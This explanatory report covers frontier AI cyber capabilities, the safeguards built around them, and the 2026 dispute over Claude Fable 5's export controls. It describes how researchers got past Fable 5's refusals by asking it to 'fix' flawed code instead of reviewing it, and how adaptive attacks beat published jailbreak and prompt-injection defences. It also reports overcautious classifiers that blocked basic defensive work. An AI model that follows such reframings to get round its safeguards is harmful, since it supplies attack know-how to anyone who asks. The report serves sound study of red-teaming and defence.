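# Dual-use capability and safeguards in frontier AI models: can jailbreaks be fixed?

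## What dual-use capability is and how models are safeguarded

A dual-use capability is a skill that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. There are familiar examples in biology and chemistry, but this report is about the ability of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, to find and exploit flaws in software. Suppose a program copies whatever a user types into a stretch of memory without checking that it fits, and a model reads the code and notices the missing check. The program's maintainer can use that finding to add the check and ship an update, while an attacker can use it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access.

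Like attackers, defenders write exploits as well as look for flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and deserves urgent attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, therefore describes the use of language models in security as inherently dual-use in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The report adds that the wording of a request rarely shows whether its author means harm, so a developer often has to consider who is asking and what the target is.

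### How strong the capability has become

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the system card, the document of test results that accompanies a new model, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Within the month, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One of AISI's two kinds of test used capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

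Real intrusions combine dozens of such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through alone. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly defended organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered, and may not apply to others.

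Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) ranks it above every other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and above all but the most skilled human specialists. Observers disagree about how sudden this advance was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of the public evidence, describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks. It also reports sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, Frontier Model Forum director Meserole argued that the models were on trend. Early in 2025, researchers had forecast that the top score on a well-known software engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored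 around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. But Meserole does not doubt that the models can do the work, and safeguards have to contend with their level of skill more than with how they reached it.

The pace of progress also matters, because a safeguard that is adequate for one model may have to protect a much stronger one within the year. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this pace with a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos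 Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

By that point, the test set had few tasks hard enough to measure further progress. The longest takes a human 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The doubling time is therefore approximate, but leaving out any single model keeps the February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, involving ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024.

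In autumn 2026, the security testing firm Irregular gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a harder test, using current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July.

The AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range, with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the median cost of a success was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A configuration error had given the models more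 initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, and again no security team was there to respond, so the runs are better evidence of the models' ability to move through a well-built network than of their ability to break in unnoticed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the range, nevertheless responded the same day with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

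AISI ran these models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public can get them to do.

### When a model crosses a threshold

The large developers have each published a framework that sets in advance how capable a model must be before it needs extra protection. These thresholds could instead be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, or on the probability of serious harm, which matters most but is almost impossible to estimate. Most firms have therefore settled on capability, as the Frontier Model Forum found when it compared its six members' frameworks.

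Two thresholds recur in firms' definitions of dangerous cyber capability. The first is for uplift, meaning what a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with little security training to mount sophisticated attacks. The second is for autonomy, and a model crosses it by carrying out a whole attack without human help. The wording varies by firm. Amazon refers to a moderately skilled user, someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive security. Meta defines its thresholds by outcome, including the automated end-to-end compromise of a corporate network that follows best practice. OpenAI has a High tier and a Critical tier above it. A model is Critical if it can, without human involvement, produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can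 devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

These definitions leave much to judgement, and the firms have not agreed on how much uplift is "significant". The frameworks mostly focus on novices and leave out the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most damage with a model's help, perhaps because those groups need the help least.

No single test can settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Benchmarks go stale once models score near the top, their answers leak into training data, and cyber ranges usually lack defenders, so the Forum recommends that firms weigh several kinds of evidence together, including expert testing and controlled trials with human participants. OpenAI used several kinds of evidence to assess GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced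 that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated the model Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for writing exploits, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then directed it at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI's decision to tighten controls more than three weeks before it confirmed the capability seems right, given how long the proof took to assemble.

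### Four kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing a model's capability. How much depends on safeguards is plain from Anthropic's summer releases. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and reserved Mythos 5, which has fewer, for a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. (A US export-control order led it to suspend both within days.)

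Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers show it examples of good answers and good refusals, then reward it for responding in the same way. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Because they sometimes miss dangerous content, a developer may set them to also block a range of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range the safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin causes false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

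Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, often after the fact. It can catch a user who splits a suspicious project into pieces that wouldn't trip a classifier individually. But human review is slow, and a researcher who probes a system for good reasons can look a lot like an attacker.

Access limits govern who may use a model and for what. Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI does for security professionals through its Daybreak programme. Vetting can fail, for example when applicants forge credentials or insiders misuse their access. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer control access, because anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters.

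Developers expect each of these safeguards to fail sometimes, so they combine them. An attacker then has to get past all of them. In security, this approach is called defence in depth.

### Jailbreaks, and why mending a model is unlike patching software

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to break a system's safeguards in order to measure or improve them. Jailbreaks vary enormously in seriousness, so one can conclude very little from the fact alone that someone has jailbroken a model. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks. Anthropic adds a category of minor jailbreaks, which get only as far as the safety margin and produce something that was probably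 harmless to begin with.

Fixing a jailbreak differs from fixing an ordinary software bug. A programmer can find the faulty line of code, change it and test it, and the same input then gives the corrected result every time. A language model has no line of code that determines when to refuse. Its behaviour emerges from billions of parameters, numerical values adjusted gradually during training, and an engineer cannot simply correct the one responsible for a bad answer. Instead, the developer can train the model further on examples of the behaviour it wants, then test whether the model behaves the same way with phrasings that were not among the examples, and whether it has started refusing harmless work. Meserole draws a related distinction between models, which fail in probabilistic ways that are hard to predict, and the computing environment around them, which allows deterministic controls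 such as a firm limit on which tools an AI agent can reach.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, this kind of training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so further training or a clever enough prompt can bring the skill back out.

A classifier is somewhat easier to fix than the main model because the developer can retrain it separately, but it too has learned its behaviour from examples. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A conventional software patch would normally close the reported hole completely and would not be expected to block legitimate users. However, the developer of a hosted model can deploy a new safeguard to every user at once,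 whereas a software patch protects only those who install it.

Jailbreaks may be defects that developers can patch, or they may be a consequence of the capability itself. There are five main views on what to do about them. The first is that jailbreaks are defects, which developers should find and fix as they do software bugs. The second is that the weakness is structural, so fixing one jailbreak leaves others to be discovered for as long as the model has the skill. The third is that developers can make jailbreaks rare, costly and detectable but should not expect to eliminate them. The fourth is that developers should keep the dangerous capability out of the model, so that a jailbreak has nothing to unlock. The fifth is that the capability will exist, and only vetted users should have access to it.

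## The 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it to the public. Officials said they acted because another company had found a way past the model's safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. During the 18 days the controls lasted, officials, Anthropic and outside security specialists argued over how much the finding mattered and what Anthropic should have done about it.

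### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, they block it, and an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development. The case for a public release depended on the classifiers continuing to keep those stronger skills out of Fable 5's answers. Less than three months earlier, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

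The government knew the release was coming. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers voluntarily show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that its release would be the order's first test case. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5, while officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) say the company failed to honour the order.

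Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company declined contract terms that would have allowed all lawful uses of its models. A couple of weeks before the dispute, the White House had threatened export controls, saying that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company revoked that access without any such threat.

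On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that the new models could be jailbroken. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, and it is unclear why its researchers were testing the safeguards. Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but it does not name them or describe what they had found.

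According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left the models online, and at about 5:20 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, states that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but did not explain why the controls were necessary.

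The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The government seems to have wanted this. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that evening when he realised the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

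### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a specialist in how organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic privately showed her Amazon's paper and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper.

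By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 did so. In several further manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

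Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw in code before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to locate weaknesses. The safeguards evidently responded more to how the user described the task than to what the answer would reveal.

Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view helping with that is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. She also argues that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic calls it a bypass but classes it as minor, because the technique only got as far as the safety margin.

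On 12 June, Anthropic described a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only scripts for testing patches, but such scripts often attempt the exploit that the patch should prevent, so she and Anthropic may be describing the same code. If so, the most worrying item in Amazon's report was also a routine patch test.

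Some press accounts made the bypass sound far more serious. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports this, and Axios's sources spoke of access to "portions" of Mythos. Mythos had alarmed people because it could find several flaws and chain them into a complete attack without human help. Kahn notes that the technique Moussouris describes did not unlock this ability.

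### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Sacks also alleged that Amodei had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk. An unnamed official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that it would do nothing because there was no real issue.

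People close to Anthropic deny that it ever refused to fix anything. They say the first call contained no technical details, only a demand to take the models down within 90 minutes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

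These accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Politico reported that Amodei had argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, which fits both versions, and nobody disputes that Anthropic left the models online until the letter came. The two sides disagree over whether Anthropic also refused a request for a fix, and the public has only their word for it. The timing somewhat supports Anthropic's account. A developer cannot train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic did not put Fable 5 back online with one until 1 July. If officials offered a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, only withdrawal was possible that afternoon. However, Anthropic could have paused access while it worked on a fix, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that either step would have prevented the controls.

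The two sides also disagreed about what standard a safeguard should meet. An administration official complained to Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Anthropic had acknowledged this possibility at launch. In its June statement, the company argued that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It had aimed instead to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to find and to detect successful attacks quickly, and had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. Axios reported that one way to resolve the dispute was for Anthropic to make its models impossible to jailbreak, but that this might not be achievable.

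Officials had other reasons for concern besides Amazon's report. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). By that reasoning, a delay was useful however good Anthropic's fix was. Semafor also reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

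The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* makes a more general argument for intervention. It argues that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5's safeguards, the model could pose a foreseeable risk large enough to prompt government action had it come from any other technology. Public evidence only partly supports the premise that the safeguards are easy to jailbreak. A simple rewording got past them within days of the launch, but on a task that was probably harmless. Nobody has published evidence that a similar rewording would have worked for a plainly dangerous request.

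### The comparison with weaker models

How much the bypass mattered depends on how much uplift it gave an attacker. Anthropic tested this by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models and published the results on 30 June.

Anthropic said that many other models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. It named its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also said that every model it tested could produce the same single exploit demonstration as Fable 5. It named eight: Kimi K2.7, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and its predecessor GPT-5.4) and five of its own, from Claude Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model. Kimi K2.7 is open-weight, so US export controls on Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from anyone.

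Anthropic is the only source for the comparison. Its post gives no success rates, prompts or number of attempts, and Moussouris does not report how Opus performed when Amazon's researchers tried it. Anthropic also described the flaws as relatively simple, and strong and weak models will both find simple flaws. Only a test on harder code could show whether asking the model to fix code also gave users access to skill that weaker models lack. The results make it plausible that Amazon's researchers gained nothing new from Fable 5, but they provide much less evidence about what a determined attacker might have gained with the same technique.

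Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls and to assess future AI risks through an open, scientific process. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories on Monday morning. Kahn reported about 100 that afternoon, and SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported more than 100. The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Google, Adobe and Sophos.

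The signatories argued that finding insecure code is a basic function of any secure coding assistant. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's test. They added that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them on launch day. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that users could not get the model to do basic defensive work.

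The letter is good evidence of what practitioners could already do with other models, but weaker evidence about Amazon's findings because, by Moussouris's account, her fellow signatories had not read the paper. The signatories also objected that the government was taking "the best capabilities" away from defenders, yet defenders would lose little if other models were equally good. Both points can be true if the other models match Fable 5 on simple code review but fall behind on harder work, which would give the government some reason to worry about that work. An administration official made roughly this point to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

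### The new classifier and the end of the controls

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, judged those changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more.

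Mythos 5, the less restricted model, returned first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), while the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. This sequence makes sense if the government worried mainly about who could use the capability, since anyone could sign up for Fable 5 but only vetted organisations would have Mythos 5.

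On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who should not have them. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the decision came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 came back online on 1 July.

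The main technical remedy was the new safety classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration. The classifier may therefore keep very little from an attacker working on the code that Amazon tested. It is more useful for harder code, where Fable 5 could have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

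Anthropic admits that the classifier causes more false positives but gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders could not weigh this drawback against the 99%, which is Anthropic's own measurement.

Amazon supported the result. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog, the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote that the company's red team had worked with Anthropic on the protections, and that the new version gave adversaries no significant new security capabilities. Amazon had a commercial interest in Fable 5's return because it sells the model to its cloud customers. But it had also raised the original alarm, so its approval is some evidence for the claim, even though Herzog published no test results.

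According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This secondhand report is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes, unless the researchers meant that the safeguards were strong by industry standards but not strong enough for this model. It also leaves unclear why the government found the original safeguards so inadequate that it stopped the release.

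Congress did not get a full answer either. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the June letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the decision had not gone through an interagency review, and said the law did not require one for a letter of this kind.

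The episode also affected other developers. While the talks continued, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Following the executive order remained voluntary, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not.

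## The view that jailbreaks are defects to be found and fixed

Software has always had flaws, but people can rely on it because researchers keep reporting them and vendors keep fixing them. On the patching view, developers can manage jailbreaks in the same way. Every model will have some, so the developer's task is to learn of them and fix them before criminals make much use of them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue for this view from the history of computer security. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws, arranged fixes with all affected vendors, and published advisories once the fixes were in place. Researchers traditionally kept a flaw private for a few months while the vendor worked on it, and could then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe AI companies can usually fix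 a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that the bigger problem is the lack of a safe way to tell them.

Repairs to a hosted model can be quick because users have no update to install. When CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. That attack depended partly on conventional software flaws, which may explain some of the speed. A closer parallel is GPT-5, where FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit led by Gleave, got past all of the model's real-time safeguards in testing. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before release. AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested and worked with the developers to improve their defences. This record still fits the patching view, since nobody expects software testers to run out of flaws to find either.

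The best recent evidence for patching comes from a July 2026 comparison of four production models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed ones. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. Of the expert-designed attacks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. These results suggest that some developers have fixed weaknesses that remain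 in other developers' models.

### From report to repair

Repair starts when somebody finds a jailbreak and tells the developer. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published advice on handling such reports in AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that a developer define clearly what counts as a success, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make each report easy to track and reproduce. Sorting through reports may take a lot of staff time. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a company without mature security management may also mishandle the reports it receives. The two agencies cautioned that a reporting programme alone does not make a model safer, and they listed how to mitigate the reported weaknesses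 as a question for further research.

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme for it on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws to companies. The programme does not pay for submissions, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider its terms unusually open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers whose models have the same weakness.

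Terms are much stricter for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for these, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Secrecy protects the public while a jailbreak still works, but after the fix it seems to protect only the developer. These agreements may also stop a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same flaw.

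At many other companies the cycle barely starts. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting any flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If that is right, a system built around quick repairs is poorly suited to jailbreaks.

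Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect reports, grade them, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each repair took. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a small step in this direction by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

Once a report arrives, the developer's staff try to reproduce the jailbreak, and some reports fail at this point. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, describes a case in which Anthropic found that some of the outputs a researcher had submitted did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources. Staff then grade the jailbreak's severity to decide how urgently to act. Developers mostly do this themselves, using criteria they do not publish, and they have a commercial reason to grade leniently.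 Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is public, however. Under it, Anthropic may raise the grade of a jailbreak that exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". So even a company that has invested heavily in fixing jailbreaks expects some to be hard to fix.

A jailbreak report may include only one or two working prompts, and a classifier trained on those alone might block little else. The developer can therefore have a language model write many more prompts that use the same trick to make other harmful requests. The developer then retrains the classifier or the main model on these prompts, and includes harmless requests so that the system does not start refusing anything that looks similar.

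Finally, the developer reruns its collection of old attacks, because retraining can undo earlier fixes, and checks how many harmless requests the system now blocks. The tests have to extend beyond the area of the original report. Using the expert attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, they found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more.

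### How far a few examples can go

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested the retraining part of this cycle. The researchers proposed that developers stop trying to build a defence that withstands every attack and instead get very good at responding to the attacks they observe. They tested six known jailbreak strategies on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, with a classifier screening the prompts sent to each model.

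The researchers gave five repair methods as few as one successful example of each strategy, along with 1,000 imitations per strategy generated by a language model. Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of unseen altered versions by 93.6%. Without the imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 per strategy.

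In another method, a language model wrote text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. These rules also worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones, as one would expect, since they depend on an attack's wording. All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests. The increase was very small for the retrained classifier, but Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because its training included harmless requests from the same collection used in the test.

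These results are impressive for so little information, but the experiment favoured the defence because the researchers chose the altered versions in advance and nobody looked for a way around the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works may be able to exploit it.

The method also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, and some attacks will succeed before then. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes a long series of exchanges than to cases where a single answer can cause serious harm. Cyber misuse includes both. An intruder who needs a model's help at every step of moving through a company network gives the developer many chances to notice, but one working exploit for widely used software could do great damage before the developer notices anything.

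### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues had to adapt most of the public jailbreaks they collected. They expected exact copies to work less well because developers patch prompts that circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism often still worked when the prompt was rewritten. A fix that blocks every attack a developer has on file can therefore still fail when someone rewrites one of them.

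In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The designers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks that took no account of the defence.

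Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence and used ample computing power. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One defence trained the model on examples of known attacks. Its reported attack success rate was 2%, which the new attacks raised to 96%. Attacks succeeded every time against another defence, which trained a model to resist jailbreaks. The most resistant of four detection systems let through 71% of attacks. Against a further defence, attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they did not know how it worked and 95% when they did.

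The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tasks, they collectively beat every defence, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Automated testing alone would have made these defences look stronger than they were.

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a repair will last. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect models against new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack used. *Rapid Response* was not among the 12 defences, but it also trains on imitations of past attacks, so its 93.6% could fall considerably against people trying to beat it.

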